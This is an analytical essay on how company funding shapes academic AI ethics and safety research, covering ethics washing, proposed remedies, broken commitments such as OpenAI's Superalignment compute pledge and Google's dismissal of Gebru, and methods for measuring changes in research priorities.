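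The comparison with tobacco holds less well for the products. Tobacco companies wanted to hide one fact, that smoking kills, and almost any honest study of smoking was bad for them. AI has many uses, and companies need accurate research on some of its dangers, such as models that give false legal advice. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that the public largely sees technology companies as beneficial, and that harm to a democracy is much harder to trace than a death from cancer. They also admit they chose tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, after colleagues had refused to believe that funding could sway them. That reaction may have helped persuade readers, but it is not evidence for the comparison.

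### How academics adapt and resist

Berman, Williams and Cohen (2024), in *A study of industry influence in the field of AI research*, asked professors what they do with company funding, which funding records cannot show. Between May 2022 and March 2023 they interviewed 90 academics from six university networks with "AI" in their description, two networks in each of the United States, Britain and Australia.

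Some interviewees had changed their research to match what companies wanted. One said that humanities scholars were "rebranding themselves" as AI ethics researchers because there was a little money in it. Another would have looked more like a traditional humanities scholar if they had not needed to build a career that the university would recognise. Many had also adopted the habits of technology companies. They described their goals as "scale" and "generalisability", and preferred methods that would work in many places to studying any one place. Researchers with these goals will probably not do long studies of a single place, such as spending three years in one law firm to find out how its trainees learn.

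Others resisted, usually without confrontation. They disputed narrow definitions of AI that would have excluded their work, or made an existing project sound closer to industry's interests and then carried on with it. Counting topics from grant titles would therefore overestimate companies' influence on these researchers. Several interviewees worried more about losing companies' interest than about having too much of it, and blamed exaggerated claims about AI for raising expectations that their research could not meet.

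Much of the pressure came from universities and public funders, which rewarded research with "impact". In practice, this meant applied work with outside partners. Insecure contracts also pushed people to keep company contacts in case they needed a job. The interviews show that a government can strengthen company influence without meaning to. They do not establish how common each response is, since the participants belonged to networks that had already embraced the AI label.

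The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, replying to Princeton CITP, suggested that companies have hired so many professors that academics may now set the companies' agenda. He also pointed out that universities, companies and governments agree on many technical priorities, such as making systems more robust, so their agendas could match without any of them controlling the others. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, offers some evidence against the first idea. In a sample of AI papers with published code, purely academic teams kept their own practices, but teams that mixed academic and company researchers leaned towards the companies' questions and ways of working. However, the academics who joined mixed teams may already have shared the companies' interests.

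Dietterich accepted that agreement breaks down over subjects such as who gains and loses power when companies deploy AI on a large scale. He wrote that academic research on these subjects has to act as a counterweight, and that researchers who take company money for it should be prepared to lose that funding.

There is less evidence on who stays in the field. Most new AI PhDs in North America go to industry, drawn by what Fast Company lists as prestige, computing power, data and "cold hard cash". But universities lose people from every speciality this way, and nobody seems to have measured whether critics leave faster than others. Research is scarce even in older fields. *The ‘snowball effect’*, a study of early-career funding from the alcohol industry, notes that there is little research on why scientists accept such money and what happens to them afterwards.

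### Ethics washing

A charge of ethics washing has two halves: that a company used ethics activity to gain reputation or avoid regulation, and that it did not change its conduct. A company that sincerely tries to change and fails is not guilty of it. The wording of its announcements will not settle the matter. Jaana Parviainen, a philosopher quoted in DIGIt0's *Big Tech’s Capitalization of AI Ethics*, observes that academics and companies now use the same terms. Conduct is a better guide, and outsiders can observe some of it:

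- Unwelcome findings. A sincere company with a weak programme publishes them and explains why it has not acted. A company that is ethics washing buries them or never commissions work that could produce them.
- The powers of outside members. Washing needs their names, but not their votes.
- Lobbying. It is a bad sign if a company cites its ethics programme to lawmakers as a reason to leave it alone.
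- Response to criticism. A weak but sincere programme gets more money, access or authority when people point out its faults, even if this takes time.

One sign alone proves little, because a small team with no budget may also reply badly to critics.

In *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019), Rodrigo Ochigame, who spent 14 months as a graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, argued that companies had enlisted universities in a lobbying effort by funding the field of research on "fair" algorithms. In Ochigame's account, governments can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that do not much affect profits, or restrict and ban it. Companies can accept the first two, Ochigame argued, and this research helps them make the case that technical adjustments are enough.

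Ochigame's main example is the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016 and which universities and charities later joined. In 2018 its staff drafted a statement on a Californian law that expanded the use of algorithms in deciding whom to jail before trial. The draft treated bias in these algorithms as a technical problem that better data could solve. Ochigame and three colleagues, who opposed such algorithms altogether, objected, and the final version added that many experts think nobody should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this a meek concession and said it was easy to make because none of the big member companies sold the software.

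By the signs listed above, the partnership gives outside members little power. One of Ochigame's colleagues wrote that no non-profit had any power in it, and the human rights organisation Access Now left in 2020, saying it had not found that the partnership changed its members' attitudes. The partnership's record on responding to criticism is mixed, since the text did change. Ochigame was a party to the dispute, but Joichi Ito, the Media Lab director who kept the lab in the partnership, also complained privately that its members "water down stuff we try to say".

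Ochigame's broader claim is harder to support. Four American cities banned facial recognition in 2019 while companies were promoting technical fixes, so the research had not ruled out bans. Ochigame also concedes that some of the work is useful and nuanced.

Anne Gerdes, a Danish scholar of technology ethics, argued in 2022 that the industry would still influence which questions AI ethics researchers study even if companies stopped funding them. In her view, researchers have been so busy dealing with problems the industry created that they frame their questions as design problems, such as how to make an algorithm fairer or easier to explain. She argues that this supports the industry's belief that technology can solve social problems, and that independent funders then adopt the same framing. Her example is a 2019 call from two Danish foundations, worth 100 million kroner, for research on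 strengthening democracy in a data-based society. She wants researchers to start from the people whom AI systems harm most and to stop treating the technology as inevitable.

Gerdes is right that a funder can be independent of companies and still accept their definition of a problem. But her argument is hard to test, because almost any research on a system already in use could count as cleaning up. People whom a biased system is already harming also have reason to want it repaired, even if they want other changes too.

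The main reply to both critics is that company researchers wrote some of the field's most cited critical work. Ochigame acknowledges that Microsoft scientists arguably founded the study of algorithmic fairness with a 2012 paper. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, showed that commercial systems, including Microsoft's, were far worse at classifying the faces of darker-skinned women than those of lighter-skinned men. In VentureBeat's *How to create space for ethics in AI* (2020), a critic who had complained of the "co-option" of computer scientists partly withdrew the charge because it overlooked how much company researchers challenge their employers from inside.

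This disproves the claim that companies only fund comfortable research. It is weaker evidence against the claim that their funding shapes which questions are studied. Cynthia Dwork, the lead author of the 2012 paper, told Ochigame that discriminatory advertising had long concerned her, and that Microsoft's managers encouraged the work because they wanted an advertising service "free of regulatory problems". Her research was sincere and valuable, and the company also needed it. Critical work inside a company can also continue only while the employer tolerates it, as Gebru discovered when Google, her next employer, dismissed her.

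The legal scholar Elettra Bietti uses the term "ethics bashing" for the opposite mistake, dismissing all ethics work as a tool of the companies. Critics who do this give a company no reason to improve a weak programme, since they will condemn it either way.

### Remedies

The argument continued in November 2026, when the student columnist Amelia Zai wrote *UCLA’s AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that* for the Daily Bruin. She pointed to a $125 million semiconductor hub that the University of California, Los Angeles had launched that year with Meta, Broadcom and three other companies. She urged researchers with such partners to consider the harm their work might do, even at the expense of their ambitions. Lucy Avetisyan, who co-chairs the university's AI committee, replied that the field needs people who can both build AI systems and question them. Max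 Mendoza, president of a student group on AI safety, thought the main obstacle was the incentives of the people, companies and countries involved.

The column gives no evidence that company partners changed any research at the university. But the interviews by Berman and colleagues support Mendoza's emphasis on incentives over Zai's appeal to conscience, because even conscientious researchers need grants. The usual proposals for changing the incentives address different kinds of influence.

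| Remedy | Influence on results | Influence on questions | Influence on who stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Warns readers, but does not remove bias | Reveals patterns if everyone discloses | None |
| Separate ethics departments | Strong, if they refuse company money | Strong on company priorities, but with less contact with engineers | Some, through posts outside computer science |
| Pooled funds | Strong, if the companies cannot choose projects | Weak on subjects that all the companies avoid | Little, if grants are short |
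| Public money | Strong | Depends on what the public funder rewards | Strong, if it pays for permanent posts |

Disclosure is the easiest of these to adopt and the least effective. Bero told the National Academies workshop that it makes bias easier to study but does not eliminate it. Even that benefit depends on researchers complying. Williams (2019), in *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics*, found two papers on algorithmic accountability in which Oxford researchers funded by DeepMind did not mention that funding. The Oxford Internet Institute replied that the same researchers had acknowledged it in other papers, which criticised the industry and called for stricter regulation. Abdalla and Abdalla want every researcher to publish a full funding history, which would have filled the large gaps in their own data. Universities have conflicts of interest too, for instance as a company's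 long-term partner, but *Institutional conflicts of interest in health-related research* reports that most institutions have no policy on them.

Abdalla and Abdalla also suggest moving AI ethics out of computer science departments. Companies could still fund technical work, but anyone who claims to study its effects on society would have to be financially independent. Gerdes objects that ethicists need to engage with technical proposals in detail and make sure that engineers hear their criticism. Experience from the Human Genome Project supports her view, since its ethics researchers had the most influence when they worked close to the scientists. A separate department with the right to visit laboratories might keep some independence and some close contact with scientists.

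Pooled funds and arm's-length programmes, such as the National Science Foundation's programme with Amazon, protect applicants but not research on subjects that the funders would rather avoid.

Long-term public funding can address all three kinds of influence. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who served on the European Union's expert group on AI, told Williams that Europe should create a network of 720 professorships in the applied ethics of AI. Permanent posts on a similar scale would let researchers build careers on questions that no company wants to fund. Short public grants would help much less, especially if applicants score higher for including a company as a partner. To get independent research on AI's social effects, a government would have to stop rewarding applicants for having industry partners when it funds that research.

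## Commitments that became costly to keep

Long-term public funding protects independent research only while the government keeps paying, and company funding has the same weakness. Partners usually give up little when they announce promises about ethics, safety and societal impact. A promise is tested when keeping it means losing money, time, reputation or political favour. Until then, outsiders can hardly tell a firm commitment from a convenient one. The Imperial lab has not visibly faced such a test yet.

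The known cases are a skewed sample because reporters cover broken promises far more often than kept ones. A vague promise is also hard to break, so the wording of a promise deserves as much attention as whether it was kept.

### The Partnership on AI and facial recognition

When the Partnership on AI started in September 2016, its founders promised to study best practices and to provide "an open platform for discussion and engagement" about AI's influence on society. In the press release, quoted by Conn (2016) in *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*, they also promised to invite academics, non-profits and specialists in policy and ethics onto the board. By 2020 more than half of the partnership's roughly 100 members were non-profit, civic or human rights groups.

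Facial recognition put the partnership under pressure that year. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the founders, were among the best-known sellers of the technology. The American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also members, had led or supported campaigns to ban it. The partnership could have lost its corporate members by supporting a ban, or the human rights groups by opposing one. The partnership published an educational guide for policymakers and took no position.

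Access Now resigned from the partnership in October 2020, about a year after joining. On joining, it said it hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harm to human rights. In its resignation letter, it complained that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the partnership. It also said that members' views differed so much that the partnership's publications were of no use to an organisation that wanted outright bans.

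Terah Lyons, the partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that its programmes had been running for only two years and that changing an industry takes time. On facial recognition, she said the partnership decided case by case where it could have the most effect. As evidence of progress, she mentioned that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a contest to detect deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings). She said other companies had changed how they handled fairness and transparency, but declined to name them. The partnership seldom disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers, so outsiders could not check her account.

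The partnership's founders provided the forum they had promised. They had never promised to support a ban, which was part of what Access Now was disappointed not to get. But the partnership was set up to formulate best practices, and it had little to say about whether anyone should use facial recognition, one of its founders' most disputed products. Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of facial recognition to American police in June 2020, during huge protests over racial justice. Given the timing, the protests probably influenced those decisions more than the partnership did.

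Lyons left soon afterwards. In February 2021 the acting executive director, Finlay (2021), wrote in the *Partnership on AI 2020 Annual Report* that the partnership had worked since its founding to build a community in AI. That is a much easier promise to keep than changing what the partnership's most powerful members sell.

### Google and the paper on language models

In its 2018 AI principles, Google committed to high standards of scientific excellence and to sharing knowledge by publishing research. The principles included no provision for papers that criticised technology Google depended on.

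In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, wrote a paper with colleagues at Google and the University of Washington. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that ever larger language models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudice from text that nobody has properly examined, and produce fluent writing that readers mistake for understanding. Google already used language models in its search engine.

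Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its employees. She asked who had made the decision and why, and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google did not meet her conditions. In early December Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before the deadline, although the company required two weeks. He also said it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's colleagues replied that Google often approved papers with less than two weeks' notice. Dean's scientific objection may have had some merit, but reviewers normally deal with a missing citation by asking the authors to add it.

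The paper appeared in March 2021 at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Google's rules bound its own staff but not Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, the two authors at the University of Washington. The published version acknowledged that seven people had written it and that some of their employers had required them to remove their names. Four names remained, including a thinly disguised version of Mitchell's. Google had dismissed Mitchell in February, saying she had broken its rules on confidential documents.

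Academic partners reacted quickly. FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship for 2021. Luke Stark, an AI ethics scholar at Western University in Canada, turned down a $60,000 research award from the company. In May, Black in AI, Queer in AI and Widening NLP, three groups that support under-represented researchers, said they would no longer take its money. Google lost some goodwill but saved a little money, while Stark and the three groups lost the funding. A boycott by recipients is therefore a weak way to enforce a promise, unless the company needs those particular recipients.

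Google apologised for how it had handled Gebru's departure, but did not withdraw its account of what happened. It promised to change how it reviewed papers, and in 2021 it also said it would double its responsible AI staff to 200. A larger team could do more research but would still need permission to publish it.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. The company promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (compute is processing power) over the next four years. The promise was to OpenAI's own staff and involved no university, but few companies have promised safety research a measurable share of their resources.

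Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to one person familiar with the team, nobody had settled how to calculate the share. It could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 to 2 per cent for three years with most of the rest in the fourth.

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity when it made the pledge and doubled its capacity every year. Over four years it would have 100, 200, 400 and 800 units, or 1,500 in total.

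| Reading of the pledge | Units for the team in each year | Total | Share of all OpenAI's computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% a year | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| Most of it in the last year | 2, 2, 2, 14 | 20 | 1.3% |

The readings of OpenAI's pledge differ by a factor of four. Each amounts to far less than 20 per cent of the company's computing, because the pledge covered only the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Under the last reading, nobody could have proved a breach before mid-2027.

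About half a dozen people told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20 per cent. Its computing came from the normal company budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and they routinely refused the team's requests for more. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

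The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it worsened after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, voted as a board member to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and the team lost the one leader with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. All the sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their equity in the company. Leike wrote under his own name that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

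Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, ten months into the four-year pledge. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other groups. John Schulman, a co-founder of the company, took over alignment research but left that August.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions about the computing power. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, publicly thanked Leike and said that safety work needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing of models in development. Many safety researchers would agree that tests on real models are useful, and this was a reason to organise the research differently, but it did not explain what had happened to the 20 per cent.

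OpenAI later contributed £5.6 million to the UK's Alignment Project. That is almost certainly worth much less than a fifth of the company's computing power in 2023, but once OpenAI has paid the money, its managers cannot reallocate it.

### A new contract for the US consortium

Governments also change the terms on which they work with companies and universities. In November 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited organisations to join a consortium attached to its new AI Safety Institute. Members would sign a cooperative research and development agreement, under which a federal laboratory and its partners share staff, equipment and results, but the laboratory pays the partners nothing. More than 280 organisations took part, including companies and universities.

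President Trump's return to office in January 2025 made the subject politically awkward. Fortune (2025) described the institute's possible "gutting" as consistent with his antipathy towards his predecessor's policies, although Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had praised NIST's work on AI. In March *Wired* reported that a revised agreement had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of members and added a request to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that the president's directive on such bias had begun to reach both government scientists and their outside partners.

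The institute itself survived, although most of its employees were still on probation and so easy to dismiss. Axios' *Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) attributes its survival partly to resistance in Congress. The institute signed an agreement with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, while Musk's government cost-cutters were considering the institute's future. Later in 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

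On 29 May 2026, NIST also renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium and required existing members to sign an amendment. The consortium's purpose had changed. Under the original notice in the Federal Register (2023), it was to help find "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics" to promote "trustworthy AI and its responsible use". The 2026 announcement keeps the phrase about techniques and metrics, but they are now to promote "the development and use of AI".

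Some of the consortium's original research continues, but its six task groups offer little to a researcher who joined in 2023 to study discrimination in hiring. One group works on evaluation methods, another on annotating the risks of AI, and a restarted group on chemical and biological security. Another still has "bias" in its name, but it works with an intelligence research agency on problems such as misinformation, leaked information and faulty reasoning, so that intelligence analysts can use language models with confidence.

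NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, give members a single approved statement about the consortium and tell them not to go beyond it. Members must also send drafts of opinion articles to NIST for clearance. The rules concern statements about the consortium and do not expressly restrict scientific papers, but they make it harder for a university to explain publicly why it disagrees with the new direction. Outsiders have little other information about the consortium. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that the agency has not published records of the consortium's meetings or achievements.

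NIST says it is broadening the consortium's scope, continuing much of the earlier work and carrying out the president's AI policy. An elected government is entitled to set new priorities, and the 2023 agreement reserved no share of any budget for safety or fairness that NIST could withdraw. Members could sign the amendment or leave. NIST expected work to resume in earnest in August 2026, so the members who stayed may have lost mainly time.

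### Cancelled research grants

American researchers with individual grants had more to lose. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began cancelling awards that it said no longer matched its priorities, ending more than 1,500 that spring. Research on diversity and inclusion was a main target. The foundation also said it would not support research on combating misinformation if the research could be used to restrict protected speech. Misinformation is a standard subject in research on AI's societal impact, so the decision directly affected work that joint programmes often promise.

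A public agency had selected these grants by peer review, and each stated an amount and an end date. But federal grant rules allow an agency to end an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities", if the award's terms provide for this. A three-year grant with such a clause may therefore not last three years if the agency's priorities change.

Some researchers got their money back through the courts. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco ordered several agencies to restore grants to researchers at the University of California. But in August the Supreme Court allowed the National Institutes of Health to cancel hundreds of millions of dollars in grants. It held that challenges to the cancellations probably belonged in a different court, one that hears claims for money against the government. A legal right to a grant is worth less if it takes a year to find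 the right court, because the university may not be able to keep paying the staff that long.

Arm's-length funding would not have prevented this, because here the public agency itself withdrew the money.

### The Alan Turing Institute

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, is a charity that works with universities, companies and government. Ethics was one of its best-known subjects, and it described its guidance on AI ethics for the public sector as the first in the world and the most cited (The Alan Turing Institute, 2024). The same description lists strategic partnerships with the intelligence agency GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence, so defence research was not new to it.

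In 2024 an expert panel recommended five more years of funding for the Alan Turing Institute, on condition that it reformed its governance. The institute called this "a significant step towards long-term sustainability" in a response published by EPSRC (2024), the research council that funds it. The institute's new strategy, Turing 2.0, concentrated on health, the environment, and defence and security.

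About fifteen months after the panel reported, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the institute to prioritise defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities", which broadly means technology that Britain controls itself. In his letter, quoted by the Scottish political magazine Holyrood, Kyle acknowledged that the institute was independent but added that it had to deliver value for money because it relied on public funding. He also wanted new leaders with relevant experience, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. Staff who complained to the charity regulator warned that the institute could collapse if it lost its £100 million of government funding.

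The BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus* reports that the institute's chair, Doug Gurr, promised to "step up at a time of national need" but said that defence should not be the "sole focus". Whistleblowers called the response "performative". A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that the institute would close, complete or spin out a significant number of projects and concentrate on research that industry or individual universities could not or would not do.

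Research on the social effects of AI seems to fit that description well, since companies have little reason to pay for it. Yet by September 2025 the institute had dropped projects on online safety, the housing crisis and health inequality, according to *Head of UK's beleaguered Alan Turing Institute resigns*, a news story archived by News Sniffer. Both directors of its public policy programme had left. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether the programme might close, the government replied that the institute was independent and was handling the consultations itself, according to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025).

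The minister's letter probably did not cause all of this. The institute had begun to reorganise before Kyle wrote, and in 2024 staff had warned the board that its credibility was in "serious jeopardy". The 2024 reviewers had criticised its governance, and the institute planned to concentrate on fewer projects as part of its own strategy. But the letter made it much riskier to include an ethics project among them.

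Jean Innes, chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, announced her resignation in September 2025, and the regulator opened a compliance case (Civil Society, *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure*, 2025). In October the institute launched a programme that still included health and the environment (Claridge, *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*, 2025). The institute's funders challenged this compromise about five months later.

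UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the research council's parent body, published a further review of the institute on 2 April 2026 (date from UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review*, 2026). The reviewers praised the institute's science but found its value for money and its fit with national strategy "not yet satisfactory". They recommended that it have a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core, and that it bring back external scientific advice and scrutiny (UKRI, *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*). UKRI asked for a plan by September 2026.

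In October the Alan Turing Institute advertised for a scientist to lead work on "sovereign language modelling", at up to £115,000 a year (*Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*). On 30 November Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that reviewers now saw "positive progress". So the institute has survived, and may be better run than before. Its ethics research had no reserved share of the budget, which left that research exposed when the institute had to choose what to keep.

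Britain's AI Safety Institute had narrowed its scope more openly. When it was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said it would no longer focus on bias or disinformation, according to Fortune. Funding for research on dangerous capabilities kept growing, and the Alignment Project began that July. Both British institutes moved away mostly from subjects about effects on society and towards ones connected with security.

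### Promises that held

Kept commitments are seldom reported, so any list of them will be incomplete. The longest-lasting one in this field's history is in genomics, where the US genome institute still spends at least 5 per cent of its research budget on ethical, legal and social questions, despite a 1996 dispute that ended the advisory group for this work. Amazon stayed with the National Science Foundation's fairness programme for all three rounds of awards, even though critics attacked its involvement from the start.

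Another example from genetics is closer to a joint programme, although its purpose was open data rather than ethics. In 1999 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, and ten drug companies set up the SNP Consortium to find common differences in human DNA, which help researchers look for genes involved in disease. The partners put about $45 million into a non-profit body, which paid academic laboratories to do the work. They promised to find 300,000 of these differences within two years and release them to the public without patent restrictions.

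Companies were then racing to patent genetic information, so each partner was giving up a possible advantage. The consortium nevertheless released about 1.4 million genetic differences by the end of 2001, nearly five times its target. Self-interest helped, because each company preferred a public map to one that a rival owned. Companies often have a similar incentive to share basic safety tests in AI, but rarely to share research on job losses, which a company may prefer that nobody does.

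Researchers have also published unwelcome results when their contracts left them free to. The University of Washington researchers could publish the language-model paper without Google. Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, was in a much weaker position when she compared thyroid drugs for the manufacturer Boots around 1990. She found that cheaper products worked as well as the company's own, but her contract required the company's written consent to publish. In January 1995, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* was about to print her paper, but she withdrew it because Boots had threatened to sue and the university would not defend her. The journal published it in 1997, after newspapers had reported the dispute and the company had given in.

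### Features of the promises that survived

| Commitment | Was there a stated amount? | Was there a deadline? | Who controlled the money? | Could researchers publish? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | No | No | The partnership | Its staff published papers, seldom naming the members involved | The forum survived but took no position on facial recognition |
| Google's AI principles | No | No | Google | Its employees needed permission; their university co-authors did not | The paper appeared; Google lost or dismissed both leaders of the team |
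| OpenAI's computing pledge | 20% of existing compute | Four years, with no yearly minimum | OpenAI | Yes, though exit agreements discouraged public criticism | OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months |
| US AI consortium | No | No | Each member paid its own costs | The rules restrict statements about the consortium | NIST removed safety and fairness from its stated aims |
| Alan Turing Institute | For the institute, but not for ethics | Five years | The institute, which depended on government grants | Not an issue in the dispute | The institute survived but dropped several social projects |
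| US genome ethics research | At least 5% | None | A public agency, under a law | Yes | Kept since 1993 |
| SNP Consortium | About $45 million | Two years | A separate non-profit body | They had to release the data | Exceeded its target |

Stating an amount did not protect OpenAI's team, because OpenAI also controlled the computing power it had promised and decided how to count it. The two promises that clearly survived also stated amounts, but each had a further safeguard. A law stopped the promisor from quietly taking back one of them, and the money for the other was already committed to a separate body.

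An outside holder is not enough either. The Turing Institute was legally independent of the government, but it needed the government's next payment.

The right to publish protects a research programme's findings but not the programme itself. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" became one of the most widely cited works on the risks of AI, but Google's ethical AI team lost both of its leaders. A university that negotiates only for the freedom to publish can therefore expect to keep its existing results, but may still lose the people who would have produced the next ones.

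Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of these features from one another or from the circumstances. Both successes come from genetics, and in both the funders had a use for the research. Congress wanted answers about genetic privacy, and the drug companies wanted the map. No case shows a company funding social research for years when the research damaged its own sales, with or without a good contract.

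Whether a deadline helps or harms depends on what has to happen before it expires. The SNP Consortium had a two-year target that was easy to count, so a failure would soon have been obvious. OpenAI gave itself four years and set no intermediate targets. If it had promised the team at least 5 per cent of its July 2023 computing power each year, and published the figure, outsiders could have checked the first year's share in the summer of 2024.

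## Measuring whether research priorities change

A company can keep every promise in its contract without changing what researchers study, because the researchers it pays might have done the same work anyway. To measure additionality (the change a programme causes), analysts need to know what the researchers would have studied without the programme. They can't observe this, so they have to estimate it, usually from similar people who had no such programme.

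### An invented example

Imagine a computer science department that publishes 200 papers a year, 10 per cent of them on safety. It starts a joint programme with a company, and five years later the share is 18 per cent. The partners might claim all eight percentage points as their achievement. In similar departments without a joint programme, however, the share rose from 10 to 16 per cent over the same period. If the department would otherwise have changed as much as the others did, the programme's effect was

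(18 − 10) − (16 − 10) = 2 percentage points,

or four papers a year. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It removes the influence of anything that affected all the departments equally, such as growing public concern about AI.

Even those four papers may not be new research. If some of the department's researchers had always tested how well image-recognition systems work on blurred pictures, and only added the word "safety" to four abstracts a year once there was money for it, the estimate would still be 2 points. The "rebranding" that Berman and colleagues heard about suggests that this is a real possibility.

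Selection could produce the same figure. The company presumably chose this department because some of its staff were already interested in safety, and it might have reached 18 per cent without any help. The equal starting point of 10 per cent does not rule this out. Looking at earlier years helps, because the comparison is unfair if the department's share was already growing faster than the others' before the programme began.

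The programme might also hire a safety researcher away from one of the comparison departments. Its count would then rise and the department's would fall, which would overstate the programme's effect because the field as a whole has gained nothing. If the programme instead releases a good safety test and the comparison departments start using it in their own papers, their share rises and the programme looks less effective than it was.

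Little of the evidence on ethics review and company funding can show what the same researchers would have done without them. The Stanford survey and the review by Fabbri and colleagues both have this limitation.

### How fast safety research has grown

The background trend in AI is so steep that it can easily hide the effect of a single programme. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025.

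| Year | All papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The number of safety papers rose 38-fold, but their share rose only 13-fold because the conferences grew. A department that started a joint programme in 2023 would probably have published far more safety research by 2025 even if the programme had no effect. Anyone who simply compared the department's output before and after would attribute the whole increase to the programme.

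Silva defines safety narrowly, as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Research on the reliability of ordinary products goes into another category, so the definition might well exclude the Imperial lab's test of whether a legal chatbot asks for missing facts. When a second language model repeated the first sorting of papers, its results matched the first model's in 98 per cent of cases. The results matched less often on whether safety or ethics was a main purpose of a paper or only a side issue.

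The total also combines different kinds of safety research. Interpretability, adversarial testing and alignment training account for 72 per cent of the 2,182 safety papers. Only 28 papers are mainly about biological risks, detecting deception, testing for dangerous capabilities, or keeping control of a system that may be working against its users. A department could triple its safety output without working on any of these topics.

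Ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 per cent of the total. Of the 4,226 ethics papers that Silva found, 58 were mainly about labour, including the work of people who label data, and 33 were mainly about environmental and societal effects. Economists and sociologists publish mostly in journals, so counts from these conferences understate the amount of research on societal impact. Still, staff in a joint programme who publish mainly at such conferences will have few colleagues there who study jobs.

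Silva's own concern was whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. None of the safety abstracts named a Black community, partly because the definitions assign most work on social bias to ethics. Still, only 11 per cent of the safety abstracts mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics abstracts.

### Companies and universities compared

These figures do not separate companies from universities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* does so for papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Safety and reliability were the subject of 18 per cent of papers from five leading companies (383 of 2,157) and 13 per cent of those from six American universities (795 of 6,104). When the analysts instead divided the credit for papers with authors from several institutions among those institutions, the shares were 16 and 12 per cent.

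Published papers are an incomplete record of what companies study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found signs that AI researchers published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a steeper fall at Google DeepMind, which may be holding back findings for competitive reasons. A company's paper count can therefore fall while its research continues. Neither count covers 2026.

In a study revised in January 2026, Ahmed and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion about companies. They collected 679,919 peer-reviewed papers from 1,771 firms with at least one AI patent and about 5.3 million from 100 leading universities, all dating from 2010 to 2022. Most of these papers were not about AI, so the team trained a classifier to find the ones on conventional AI and on responsible AI.

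The classifier combined two models. SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text, read each abstract, while a second model used the title and the name of the journal or conference. The final score was

0.7 × (score from the abstract) + 0.3 × (score from the title and venue),

and a paper counted as responsible AI if its score exceeded 0.5. The training set had 7,355 papers, of which 930 were examples of responsible AI, initially drawn from the three main conferences on the subject. The classifier therefore learned to recognise what those conferences publish, and could miss a study of wages in an economics journal.

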